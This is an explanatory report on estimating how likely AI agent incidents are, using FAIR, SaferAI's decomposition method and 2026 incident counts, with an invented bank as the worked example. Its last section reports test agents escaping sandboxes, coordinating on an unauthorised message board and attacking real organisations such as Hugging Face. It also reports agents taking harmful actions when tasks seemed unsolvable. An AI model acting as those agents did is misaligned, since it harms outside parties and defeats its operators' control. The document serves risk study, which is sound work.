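# Estimating the probability of AI agent incidents that have little or no track record

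## What risk models ask for and why the number is missing

A quantitative risk model estimates how often a harm is likely to occur and how much it will cost when it does, so that people can compare those figures with the cost of preventing it. Insurers use such models to set premiums, banks to decide how much capital to hold, and regulators to judge whether a risk is tolerable. For car accidents and house fires, an insurer can get a usable estimate of next year's frequency by dividing last year's claims by the number of policies in force and adjusting for trends.

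Risk modellers cannot yet estimate the probability of AI agent incidents by counting past cases. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing the steps themselves and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Criminals have begun using them to break into companies, and agents at several AI developers have gone beyond what their operators authorised. These cases are recent, and nobody knows how many other attempts failed or how much agent activity passed without incident.

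Take a mid-sized bank whose directors want to know the chance that it will lose at least $1 million in the next 12 months through an intrusion in which an AI agent, not a person, chose and carried out most of the steps. The bank has never suffered such a loss, and its insurer has no table in which to look the number up. (Every figure given for this bank is invented, to show the arithmetic.)

### How FAIR builds an annual loss

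The usual way to break a cyber loss into parts is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the most mature attempt to bring actuarial-style methods to cyber risk. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst describes one loss scenario and then estimates how many times a year someone or something will act against the asset in a way that could cause the loss (threat event frequency), the probability that such an attempt succeeds (susceptibility), and the size of the loss when it does (loss magnitude). In the simplest form the three multiply:

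expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average loss per success

Suppose the bank faces 8 serious attempts a year by AI agents, 0.5% of them end in a loss of $1 million or more, and such losses average $3 million. The bank should then expect 8 × 0.005 = 0.04 such losses a year, or one every 25 years, and an average annual loss of 0.04 × $3 million = $120,000. In about 96 years out of 100 it would have no such loss, and in the others it would lose at least $1 million. To estimate the spread of possible annual losses, analysts often give each input a range instead of a single value and draw from the ranges thousands of times (Monte Carlo simulation).

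*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which covers AI risks from cyberattack to loss of control, uses the same structure as FAIR. It multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence runs to its end and by the resulting harm. Whichever framework the bank picks, it needs a frequency, and an error in the frequency changes the expected loss by the same factor. If the true number of attempts is 80 and not 8, the expected loss is ten times higher, at $1.2 million.

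Of the three inputs, loss magnitude has the best data. A fraudulent transfer of $3 million costs the bank $3 million whether a person or an agent arranged it, so older cases still inform the estimate. The data are still thin, however. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry consortium's parallel version of the FAIR standard, notes that many organisations never measure their losses, and that most losses are small while a few are very large. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring the work of AI agents, uses cost components from cyber claims records but does not treat those records as direct evidence of how often agents will cause a claim.

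The main missing figure is the number of attempts. A bank's logs record plenty of failed attacks but rarely show whether a person or an agent carried them out. Attackers disclose very little, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out, and what they do disclose is mostly about successes. Jackson and colleagues add that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even where other sources confirm it. They also expect that as AI spreads through criminal operations, it will become harder to find clean data on attacks without AI to use as a comparison.

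Susceptibility has the same problem. The Open Group gives two ways to estimate it. The first is to observe the fraction of attempts that end in loss, which requires a count of attempts. The second is to compare the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences, both expressed as percentiles of the attacker population, so that a control at the 80th percentile should stop the least capable 80% of attackers. Cheap agents change the level of capability that each percentile represents. If people who ranked near the bottom last year can now rent an agent that works near the top, the same control stops fewer of them, although nothing inside the bank has changed.

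An analyst can also split the number of attempts into the number of contacts with the asset and the probability that a contact leads to action. According to the FAIR Institute, that probability depends, for a rational attacker, on the perceived value of acting, the effort and the risk. The split helps analysts think about what AI agents change, since agents reduce the effort. But it doesn't provide any data, and the standard lets analysts stop at whatever level of detail their data support.

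### AI agent attacks and unsanctioned agent actions

News coverage tends to group two kinds of incident together. In an AI agent attack, a person or group directs an agent that chooses and carries out most of the steps. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a hacker who gave brief instructions to agents that then broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. An unsanctioned agent action is a harmful or out-of-bounds act that the agent's operator did not authorise. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies without direct human instruction.

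A single rate covering both criminals' attacks with agents and agents' unsanctioned actions would be hard to interpret, because the two have different causes. The rate of attacks depends on how many criminals have capable agents, how much the targets are worth to them and how likely they are to get caught. The rate of unsanctioned actions depends on how developers trained the agent, what access its operator gave it and how well the operator contained it. For example, a police operation against a ransomware gang should lower the rate of attacks without changing the rate of unsanctioned actions.

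Exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred, differs too. The natural unit is the bank-year (one bank operating for one year) for attacks on banks and the agent run for unsanctioned actions. A bank that deploys no agents still faces attacks every day, but it has no agents of its own that could overstep, though another organisation's agent could still reach it. If a bank doubles its use of agents, it doubles its exposure to unsanctioned actions by them, other things equal, but does not necessarily attract more criminals.

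Victims, security firms and police learn of attacks, whereas unsanctioned actions come to light mainly when developers search their own logs. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists a series of company announcements from recent months. It also includes a discovery by an outside research lab, Transluce, which reported on 28 September that agents had tried, apparently without success, to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. Because reports can come months after an incident, any count for the latest few months is likely to be too low.

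FAIR suits attacks better than unsanctioned actions. The Open Group describes malicious programs as "extensions of their human creators", which fits a criminal's agent but fits poorly when an agent breaks out of a test its operator meant it to stay in. The FAIR Institute does allow for technological threat agents that cause harm by accident, so the arithmetic can still apply, but an analyst would have to replace the attacker's weighing of gain and risk with something else, such as the share of runs in which an agent takes unsanctioned actions. Jackson and colleagues go further, writing that frameworks of this family, designed for human-driven threats, do not account for AI systems as autonomous threat actors at all. Insurers have the same difficulty with their contracts, where Rooprai and Saini found it unsettled whether an autonomous AI system meets the definition of a cyber attacker.

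The bank is asking about AI agent attacks. If its directors also worry about unsanctioned actions, the analyst can estimate the annual rate of those actions separately, using evidence specific to them, and add it to the annual rate of attacks.

### From an annual rate to a probability

The 0.04 in the bank example is an annual rate, the expected number of events per year. Directors usually want the probability of at least one event in the year. The two numbers are almost equal when they are small, so the FAIR Institute treats a loss frequency of 1 in 20 years as a 5% chance over the next 12 months. This shortcut fails as rates grow, since two expected losses a year cannot mean a 200% chance.

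To get the exact conversion, cut the year into n equal slices and let each carry an independent chance r/n of an event. The chance that the whole year passes without one is (1 − r/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−r) as the slices get thinner. Hence:

probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−r)

With r = 0.04, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.961 = 0.039, or 3.9%. A rate of one event every 20 years gives 4.9%, one event a year gives 63%, and two a year give 86%. Solving for the rate gives r = −ln(1 − P), so an expert's estimate of a 10% probability implies a rate of about 0.105 events a year.

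The formula still holds if the rate climbs during the year, as it might if agents improve, provided r is the total for the 12 months. It matters more that incidents are independent. If one newly discovered flaw lets attackers hit the same bank three times in a month, losses cluster in a few bad years, and the probability of at least one loss in a given year is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

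### What a probability means without a history

When an insurer says that 4% of drivers will make a claim, the number describes a frequency in a large group. The bank's 3.9% expresses a degree of belief, because there is no such group to count. An analyst who holds that belief should think the loss about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 1,000 balls in which 39 are red. The accuracy of an analyst's probabilities can be measured once the same person has given them for many questions and the answers are known.

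One measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 4% chance, about 8 should happen. Similarly, 90% intervals should contain the true value nine times in ten. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell a dangerous case from a safe one, by giving the long-run average for every question.

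The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling cases apart. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. For a forecast of 4%:

- no loss occurs: (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016
- a loss occurs: (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles every score. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating exactly what they believe, so shading a number up or down to look prudent makes their expected score worse.

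When events are rare, the score takes a long time to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the true chance is 4% on every question, and one expert says 4% while another says 1%. The better expert's expected lead is only 0.0009 per question, and that lead takes roughly 700 independent questions to reach twice its standard error, so one year at one bank provides almost no evidence of who is better. A year without earthquake damage is the most likely outcome whether the true chance is 2% or 20%, so one such year is weak evidence about an estimate of 10% to 20%, although The Open Group writes that later years will show whether such an estimate is accurate. Analysts who rely on experts therefore score them on other questions with known answers.

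A probability of 3.9% can also reflect two different states of knowledge. If 100 banks like this one have independent losses and the analyst knows that the rate is 0.04, about four of them will suffer a loss next year, give or take two. That scatter is chance variation, which research cannot remove. If the analyst instead thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.004 or 0.076, the probability for any one bank is still 3.9%, but the expected number of losses across the 100 banks is either less than one or about seven. An insurer that based its premiums on four losses would charge far too much in the first case and far too little in the second.

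This kind of ignorance shrinks with evidence. If all 100 banks went a year without a loss, the analyst could nearly rule out the higher rate, because the chance of a loss-free year at that rate is only about 1 in 2,000. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large ignorance about AI to a lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to the models, and training methods that leave even developers unable to fully explain how a system works. A single figure of 3.9% doesn't show how uncertain the rate is, so the estimate should include a range.

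### The record in December 2026

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public tracker of real attacks in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026, with 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. The AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. A separate tracker, Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), covers unsanctioned agent actions.

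An insurer would want to divide such a count by exposure, but there is no suitable measure of exposure. Each entry is one published operation, so a campaign that breaks into 100 companies counts once, and an attack that nobody wrote up is left out. Part of the growth may reflect increased interest among journalists and security firms. Even if all of the growth is real, when the frequency more than doubles in a year, one year's average is a poor predictor of the next year's.

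The cases also differ from one another, and few resemble the bank's. The hackers in the Reuters report targeted retailers' websites, credit card data and a cryptocurrency exchange. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), published by The Hacker News in November, covers a warning from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, about attacks closer to the bank's case. But those attacks were AI-assisted, and it is unclear how many of the steps a person took. Intelligent Insurer's *Resilience data reveals AI's real impact on cyber insurance losses* (2026) reports that the clearest effect of AI on losses in the cyber insurer Resilience's claims data through July was more convincing social engineering (tricking employees), not autonomous attacks.

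Insurers have mostly not priced the risk of AI agent incidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests in the industry's standard checklist for insurability, including the one for loss frequency. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that existing policies already expose insurers to risks from agents, and that this exposure is largely unpriced. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers read insurers' filings and found that most of the market has neither explicitly covered nor explicitly excluded AI losses.

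Even the number of AI agent attacks on record varies with the analyst's definition. The AI ran 25 of the 289 listed attacks on its own and another 67 semi-autonomously, so the count can be anywhere from 25 to 92, depending on what "most of the steps" means.

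## Defining the event and breaking it into parts

A forecast, like the count of past attacks, depends on how people read its wording. Suppose a director asks how likely "a major AI agent attack" on the bank is next year. One analyst might think of any break-in that makes the news, while another thinks of a theft big enough to hurt the annual results. They could answer 20% and 2% even if they agree about what criminals are likely to do.

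The first rule in OTexts' *4.2 Key principles*, part of a forecasting textbook, is to set the task clearly and avoid vague expressions. AI developers often break that rule when they publish the levels of cyber risk at which they would act. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many of these thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". Developers also tend not to specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. A few thresholds are more precise. Magic's is a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, and Meta's refers to software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find.

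### Wording the event

A question is well worded if two strangers who read the file on an incident a year later would give the same answer. The bank's analyst might replace the director's question with this one: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an intrusion by outsiders, in which an AI agent chose and carried out more than half of the steps, cost this bank at least $1 million?" This is still too short to settle borderline cases, so the analyst adds definitions (invented for this example, like the bank's figures).

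| Matter to settle | Definition for the bank | A case it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone outside the bank set the agent to work against it without its permission | Hired security testers don't count, nor does an agent that escaped from a developer's test |
| Autonomy | The agent chose and carried out more than half of the steps that investigators list between first access and loss | A person who picks each step and has the agent type the commands doesn't count as an agent attack |
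| Target | This bank, including systems that suppliers run for it | A break-in at a payments supplier counts if the bank bears the loss |
| Loss | Money the bank fails to recover within 90 days, plus repairs and compensation to customers, before any insurance payout | A $3 million transfer doesn't count if the bank gets $2.5 million back and has few other costs |
| Period | The first theft or damage falls within the dates | A break-in in December 2026 counts if the theft comes in January |
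| Source | The written report of an outside investigation firm, as it stands on 30 June 2028, with a named reviewer for disputes | A newspaper's account of the attack settles nothing |
| Unknown AI role | The reviewer records the case as "undetermined" | The analyst reports such cases separately |

Autonomy is the hardest to define. Early in 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Jackson and colleagues say in the same passage that the agent scanned, broke in and stole data autonomously and that humans were heavily involved in directing the operation. Both can be true. The case counts if the rule only concerns who carried out the steps. If the rule also concerns who chose them, as the bank's does, the answer depends on what is in the logs. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is easier to classify, because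 AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

Investigators will often be unable to tell whether a person or an agent was choosing the steps, and how the question counts those cases can change the answer a lot. Suppose the true chance of the event is 4%, but investigators can establish the agent's role in only half of such cases. If undetermined cases count as "no", the correct answer is 2%, and an expert who gives the true 4% will look too pessimistic. If they count as "yes", ordinary human break-ins will inflate the answer.

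It is safer to ask separately how likely it is that any intrusion costs the bank $1 million and, if one does, how likely it is that an agent did most of the work. The bank can answer the first question from its own accounts, whoever the attacker was. For the second, the analyst can give a low figure that counts only confirmed cases and a high figure that adds the undetermined ones.

Analysts can test a definition with little effort before using it by asking two colleagues to judge independently whether each of ten past incidents fits it. Any disagreement suggests that the definition needs work.

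### SaferAI's six steps

After defining the event, the analyst can estimate its rate directly or build the estimate up from parts. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for building it up from parts in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

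**Step 1** is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's lists allow about 560 combinations, from which SaferAI kept those that are common and realistic and in which AI should make a noticeable difference. It groups banks with hospitals and technology companies as "financially attractive and data-rich" targets. A bank would want separate scenarios for fraudulent transfers, ransomware and extortion over stolen data, and would add up their rates. Leaving out a scenario makes the total too low, which is why experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop on AI risk modelling suspected that many current models give only a lower bound. The example below treats all intrusions as one scenario to keep the arithmetic short.

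**Step 2** is to split the scenario into four factors:

expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

FAIR uses a single figure for the number of attempts. SaferAI splits it into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI can bring in people who could not attack before and let existing criminals attack more often. For the bank, suppose 200 groups use agents against banks of its size, each group makes 20 serious attempts a year, and they spread these evenly over 1,000 banks. That makes 200 × 20 / 1,000 = 4 attempts a year on each bank.

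"Attempt" also needs a definition. A single phishing campaign can reach thousands of companies, and SaferAI's researchers found that some stages of an attack belong to the campaign and others to the attack on one victim. The bank should count attacks on itself. It could call an attempt serious once the agent goes beyond scanning and acts on a particular weakness in the bank's systems. The earlier example had 8 attempts a year with a 0.5% chance of success. A stricter definition might halve the count to 4 and double the chance of success to 1%, which leaves the rate of losses at 0.04 a year. The analyst goes wrong only by mixing definitions, for instance by multiplying a loose count of attempts by the success rate for serious ones.

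The chance of success is a chain of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given":

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving from one machine to another and taking data out. Experts need only estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, because an attack ends at the first failure. This condition matters because the agents that get into a bank are, on average, better than those that fail. An expert who pictures the average agent when estimating the chance of completing a theft will therefore give too low a figure for agents already inside.

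A step belongs in the chain only if failing at it would end the attack. SaferAI sometimes gives reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) a 100% chance of success, because an attacker who fails at it never launches an attempt. Those failures already reduce the number of attempts, so including them in the chain would count them twice.

Some steps have alternatives. Let the agent have a 3% chance of getting into the bank by tricking an employee and a 2% chance of doing so through a flaw in a public website. If it can try both, and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is:

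0.03 + 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0494, or about 5%

If trying one method rules out the other, and attackers choose each half the time, the chance is only 2.5%. SaferAI calls this arrangement CHOICE. It uses OR where the attacker can try both methods, and AND where the attacker needs every part.

Once inside, let the agent have a 50% chance of reaching the payment system, then a 50% chance of getting a transfer past the approval checks, then an 80% chance that the loss reaches $1 million. Together these make 20%. The bank's annual rate is:

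4 attempts × 0.05 chance of access × 0.20 chance that access costs $1 million = 0.04

As before, this means a 3.9% chance of at least one such loss in the year.

In **step 3**, the analyst estimates every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using incident data, case studies and an expert's review. In **step 4**, the analyst picks measurable signs of what AI can do. SaferAI uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. It wanted benchmarks that models were far from mastering, and in October 2025 the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an analyst should check that the best scores are still well below 100%. In **step 5**, experts estimate the uplift, meaning the change in each factor when attackers have AI of a stated capability. For each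 of about five benchmark tasks, they estimate the factor's value if that task were the hardest the attacker's AI could solve.

Step 3 works poorly for the bank's event. A world without AI has no AI agent attacks, so the baseline is zero, and so is any multiple of it. SaferAI acknowledges this difficulty for any attack of a brand new type. The two questions suggested above can avoid it, because intrusions by attackers of any kind have a baseline above zero.

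### Turning the factors into a range of losses

**Step 6** is to combine the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from a quantity to one it influences. Each node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, the arrows run from benchmark scores to the factors. When a better model comes out, the analyst updates the scores, and the software recalculates everything that depends on them.

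The experts' answers are ranges, so the software has to multiply ranges. SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's best guess and interval. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of actors it uses a stretched version called PERT, whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If there could be from 1 to 16 attempts on the bank, with 4 the most likely, the average is (1 + 16 + 16) / 6 = 5.5. People tend to give the most likely value when asked for a best guess, so an analyst who multiplies best guesses will often get too low a total.

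The software then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, with each draw taking all its values from one expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts within a draw would lose that connection.

SaferAI's results show how uncertain the average annual loss is, but not how much losses vary from year to year. The bank's directors care about a particular year, so their analyst needs a second stage of simulation. After each draw of the factors, the computer draws the number of losses in that year and the size of each. SaferAI mentions a two-level simulation like this as a possible extension. With the rate fixed at 0.04 losses a year, 100,000 simulated years would contain about 96,080 with no loss, 3,840 with one and 80 with two or more. If one loss in ten exceeds $10 million, the bank has a 3.9% chance of a loss above $1 million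 and about a 0.4% chance of one above $10 million. Repeating the calculation for other amounts gives the whole distribution.

The estimate is least reliable for large losses. SaferAI's experts give ranges for the average damage, but a few extreme cases can account for much of that average, so the researchers recommend modelling the extremes separately.

### How errors grow

Errors in the individual figures can compound when the figures are multiplied. If the bank really faces 6 attempts a year, with a 7.5% chance of access and a 30% chance that access costs $1 million, each of the analyst's figures was too low by a third. The true rate is then 0.135 a year, more than three times the estimate, and the chance of a loss is 12.6%. If each figure was instead 50% too high, the true rate is 0.012 and the chance is about 1.2%.

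Small errors in the estimate for each step matter more in longer chains. An attack with ten steps succeeds 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance of success, but only 11% of the time if each has an 80% chance. Few experts could say with confidence whether the chance for a given step is 80% or 90%.

Errors in the factors partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of the bank's three factors lies between half and twice the best guess, with lognormal uncertainty (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the annual rate runs from 0.012 to 0.13. If they are perfectly correlated, it runs from 0.005 to 0.32. The average rate also rises, from 0.052 to 0.089, because the high values raise it more than the low values lower it. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that estimates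 built by multiplication are especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts.

Such correlation is likely here. An analyst who underestimates agents will probably underestimate how many criminals use them, how often those criminals get in and how much they steal. The factors themselves also rise and fall together. The table below shows the bank in two equally likely situations, one in which criminals can get cheap and capable agents next year and one in which they can't.

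| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of access | Chance that access costs $1 million | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals have capable agents | 7 | 9% | 32% | 0.2016 |
| They do not | 1 | 1% | 8% | 0.0008 |
| Average | 4 | 5% | 20% | 0.1012 |

The averages are still 4, 5% and 20%, and their product is still 0.04. But the average of the two rates is 0.101, and the chance of at least one loss is 9.2%, not 3.9%. The analyst would have missed more than half of the risk by treating the factors as independent.

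According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that factors are independent, usually without justification. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Checking every pair of factors quickly becomes impractical, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. SaferAI deals with part of the problem by making many factors depend on the same benchmark scores. The two situations in the table connect the bank's factors in a similar way, because they act as a node for criminals' access to agents, with arrows to all three factors. SaferAI expects a higher chance of success to attract more attackers, but it does not model that link.

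This favors using few factors. Splitting the event into more steps makes each question easier to answer and shows which step stops most attacks. But it also forces the analyst to specify particular routes into the bank, and real attackers may use another. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, and the product of their estimates is then not the probability of any attack they had in mind. SaferAI stops splitting a step when experts can estimate it, or when data exist on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

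### Asking for the total directly

One objection to SaferAI's method is that experts might give a better answer if the analyst described the AI model to them in full and asked for the total annual damage. Multiplying fixed estimates misses how a change in one part can affect the others. Suppose better agents double the chance of getting into the bank, from 5% to 10%. The calculation then doubles the annual rate from 0.04 to 0.08. But robbing banks now pays better, so the number of attempts may double too, which raises the rate to 0.16. If banks tighten their payment checks after a few thefts and the chance that access costs $1 million falls from 20% to 5%, the rate returns to 0.04. An expert estimating the total can account for these effects and for factors outside the chain, such as a government crackdown or defenders using AI to fix their own software first.

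The second part of the objection is that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. A model built by the organisers then hides that disagreement, because it uses a structure that many of the experts would reject.

SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. People answering a broad question may each imagine a different attack, so they can disagree about the total because they read the question differently. Dividing the risk into parts also shows where it comes from, which a bank needs to know before deciding which defence to pay for. The researchers accept that treating attack and defence as fixed is a serious weakness of their model, and that recombining the parts might lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. Adding mathematical links between the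 factors would help only if somebody could estimate the strength of each link.

The reply is stronger on usefulness than on accuracy. SaferAI has not compared the two approaches on the same risk, for lack of time and money, so nobody knows which works better for AI-enabled attacks. No one has shown, either, that experts who give a total work through how criminals and banks would react.

Research on other subjects gives mixed support to decomposition. MacGregor, in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies of questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Splitting the question improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. The rate of AI agent attacks is also uncertain, but the finding may not carry over to it, because attackers and banks react to each other and attackers, unlike film buyers, may change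 their behaviour to defeat a forecast.

Gomez, Rios and colleagues studied forecasts of other people's decisions in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024). In April 2019 they asked 96 people, among other things, whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated May's chance of winning and the lowest chance of winning at which she would call one. The researchers used four formulas to combine those two estimates, and three of the four beat the direct forecasts on the Brier score. The fourth, which assumed that people always act when the odds are good enough, did worse because its forecasts were nearly all 0% or 100%. The formulas tended to help the weaker forecasters and harm the best ones. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a flat 50% would have.

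That experiment suggests a way to answer part of the objection. An analyst can break down the attacker's decision as well as the attack, by asking what a group would gain from robbing a bank, what chance of success it would want before trying, and what chance it has. The estimated number of attempts then rises when attacks get easier, as the critics say it should.

A direct question is better when experts know the whole field well, when criminals and defenders are reacting to each other quickly, or when the outcome has a track record but the steps do not. If an insurer has good data on how often banks lose $1 million to intruders, for example, there is no need to estimate that frequency by multiplying probabilities for 14 tactics. Decomposition is better when there is evidence for the parts but not for the whole, or when the bank has to decide which defence to improve. The bank can gather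 evidence on two of its three factors by hiring testers to see how often an agent gets in and by trying out its own payment checks. Its estimate of the third, the number of attempts, has to come almost entirely from outside sources.

For most estimates it makes sense to do both. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a forecasting system that splits a question into up to five smaller ones, each with its own rules for settling the answer. The AI forecasters who answer the smaller questions never see the main one, so their view of the overall probability cannot influence their answers. A final forecaster gets the main question and all the smaller forecasts.

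The bank can do the same with human experts. Suppose they put the chance of a loss at 10% when asked directly, which implies a rate of 0.105 losses a year, but their answers about the parts give 0.04. Changing a single factor would close the gap if the bank faced 10 or 11 attempts a year instead of 4, if the chance of access were 13% instead of 5%, or if the chance that access costs the bank $1 million were 53% instead of 20%. The analyst can ask the experts which of these they find believable. If they reject all three, they may have in mind a route to the money that the model leaves out, several smaller errors may add up, or the 10% may be too high.

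## Turning the few known incidents into rates

Most reports of AI agent incidents give a count of events but not the exposure needed to turn it into a rate. The AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published both in the summer of 2026. An independent review of an incident at OpenAI gave enough detail for a rough rate. All of these cases were unsanctioned agent actions during tests of hacking ability, not the crime the bank is asking about. But they are the best-measured cases so far, and an analyst who uses them has to solve most of the problems of working with a handful of events.

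### The counts published in 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. The agents found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that might help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident.

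Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The review focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

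OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs in total, with four attacking the same company in one incident and one run in each of the other two. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and the usual filters against hacking were off.

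In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, a single run from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did) and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much smaller test, with 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no resulting harm.

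| Source | Runs with an incident | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first review | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| Anthropic, wider scan | 7 | About 481 million | 1.5 per 100 million |
| AISI | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| METR, on OpenAI | About 700 | Tens of thousands | Roughly 1% to 4% |

The highest rate is more than five million times the lowest. A company that runs a million agent tasks a year would expect 0.015 incidents at the lowest rate, 43 at the rate from Anthropic's first review, and 82,000 at AISI's rate.

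### Why the rates are so far apart

Most of the gap comes from the denominators. An agent can attack an outside company only if it can reach the internet, and it is much more likely to attack one if its task is to hack something. All 122 AISI runs had both internet access and a hacking task. In Anthropic's wider scan, 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and many came from work unrelated to hacking. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the agent could actually reach the internet. Anthropic's seven runs would give a rate of 0.7% if there were 1,000 such tests, or 7%, close to AISI's rate, if there were 100.

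The numerators also differ. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real system, while AISI counted attempts. The attempts in AISI's most serious cases failed, so Anthropic might not have counted them.

The rate also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs with incidents. That is 9 of its 43 runs (21%), against 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models together. AISI's 8% is an average over the models it tested, and would have been higher with more Mythos 5 runs. In the OpenAI case, an internal research model did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at about 5%.

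Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic built a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. These percentages are far above any rate in the table because every run put the model in a situation where it could cause harm. In ordinary use, the rate is the chance that such a situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model then acts badly.

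Hard tasks seem to make such situations more common. Some of AISI's prompts contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, and the OpenAI agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. But AISI notes that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

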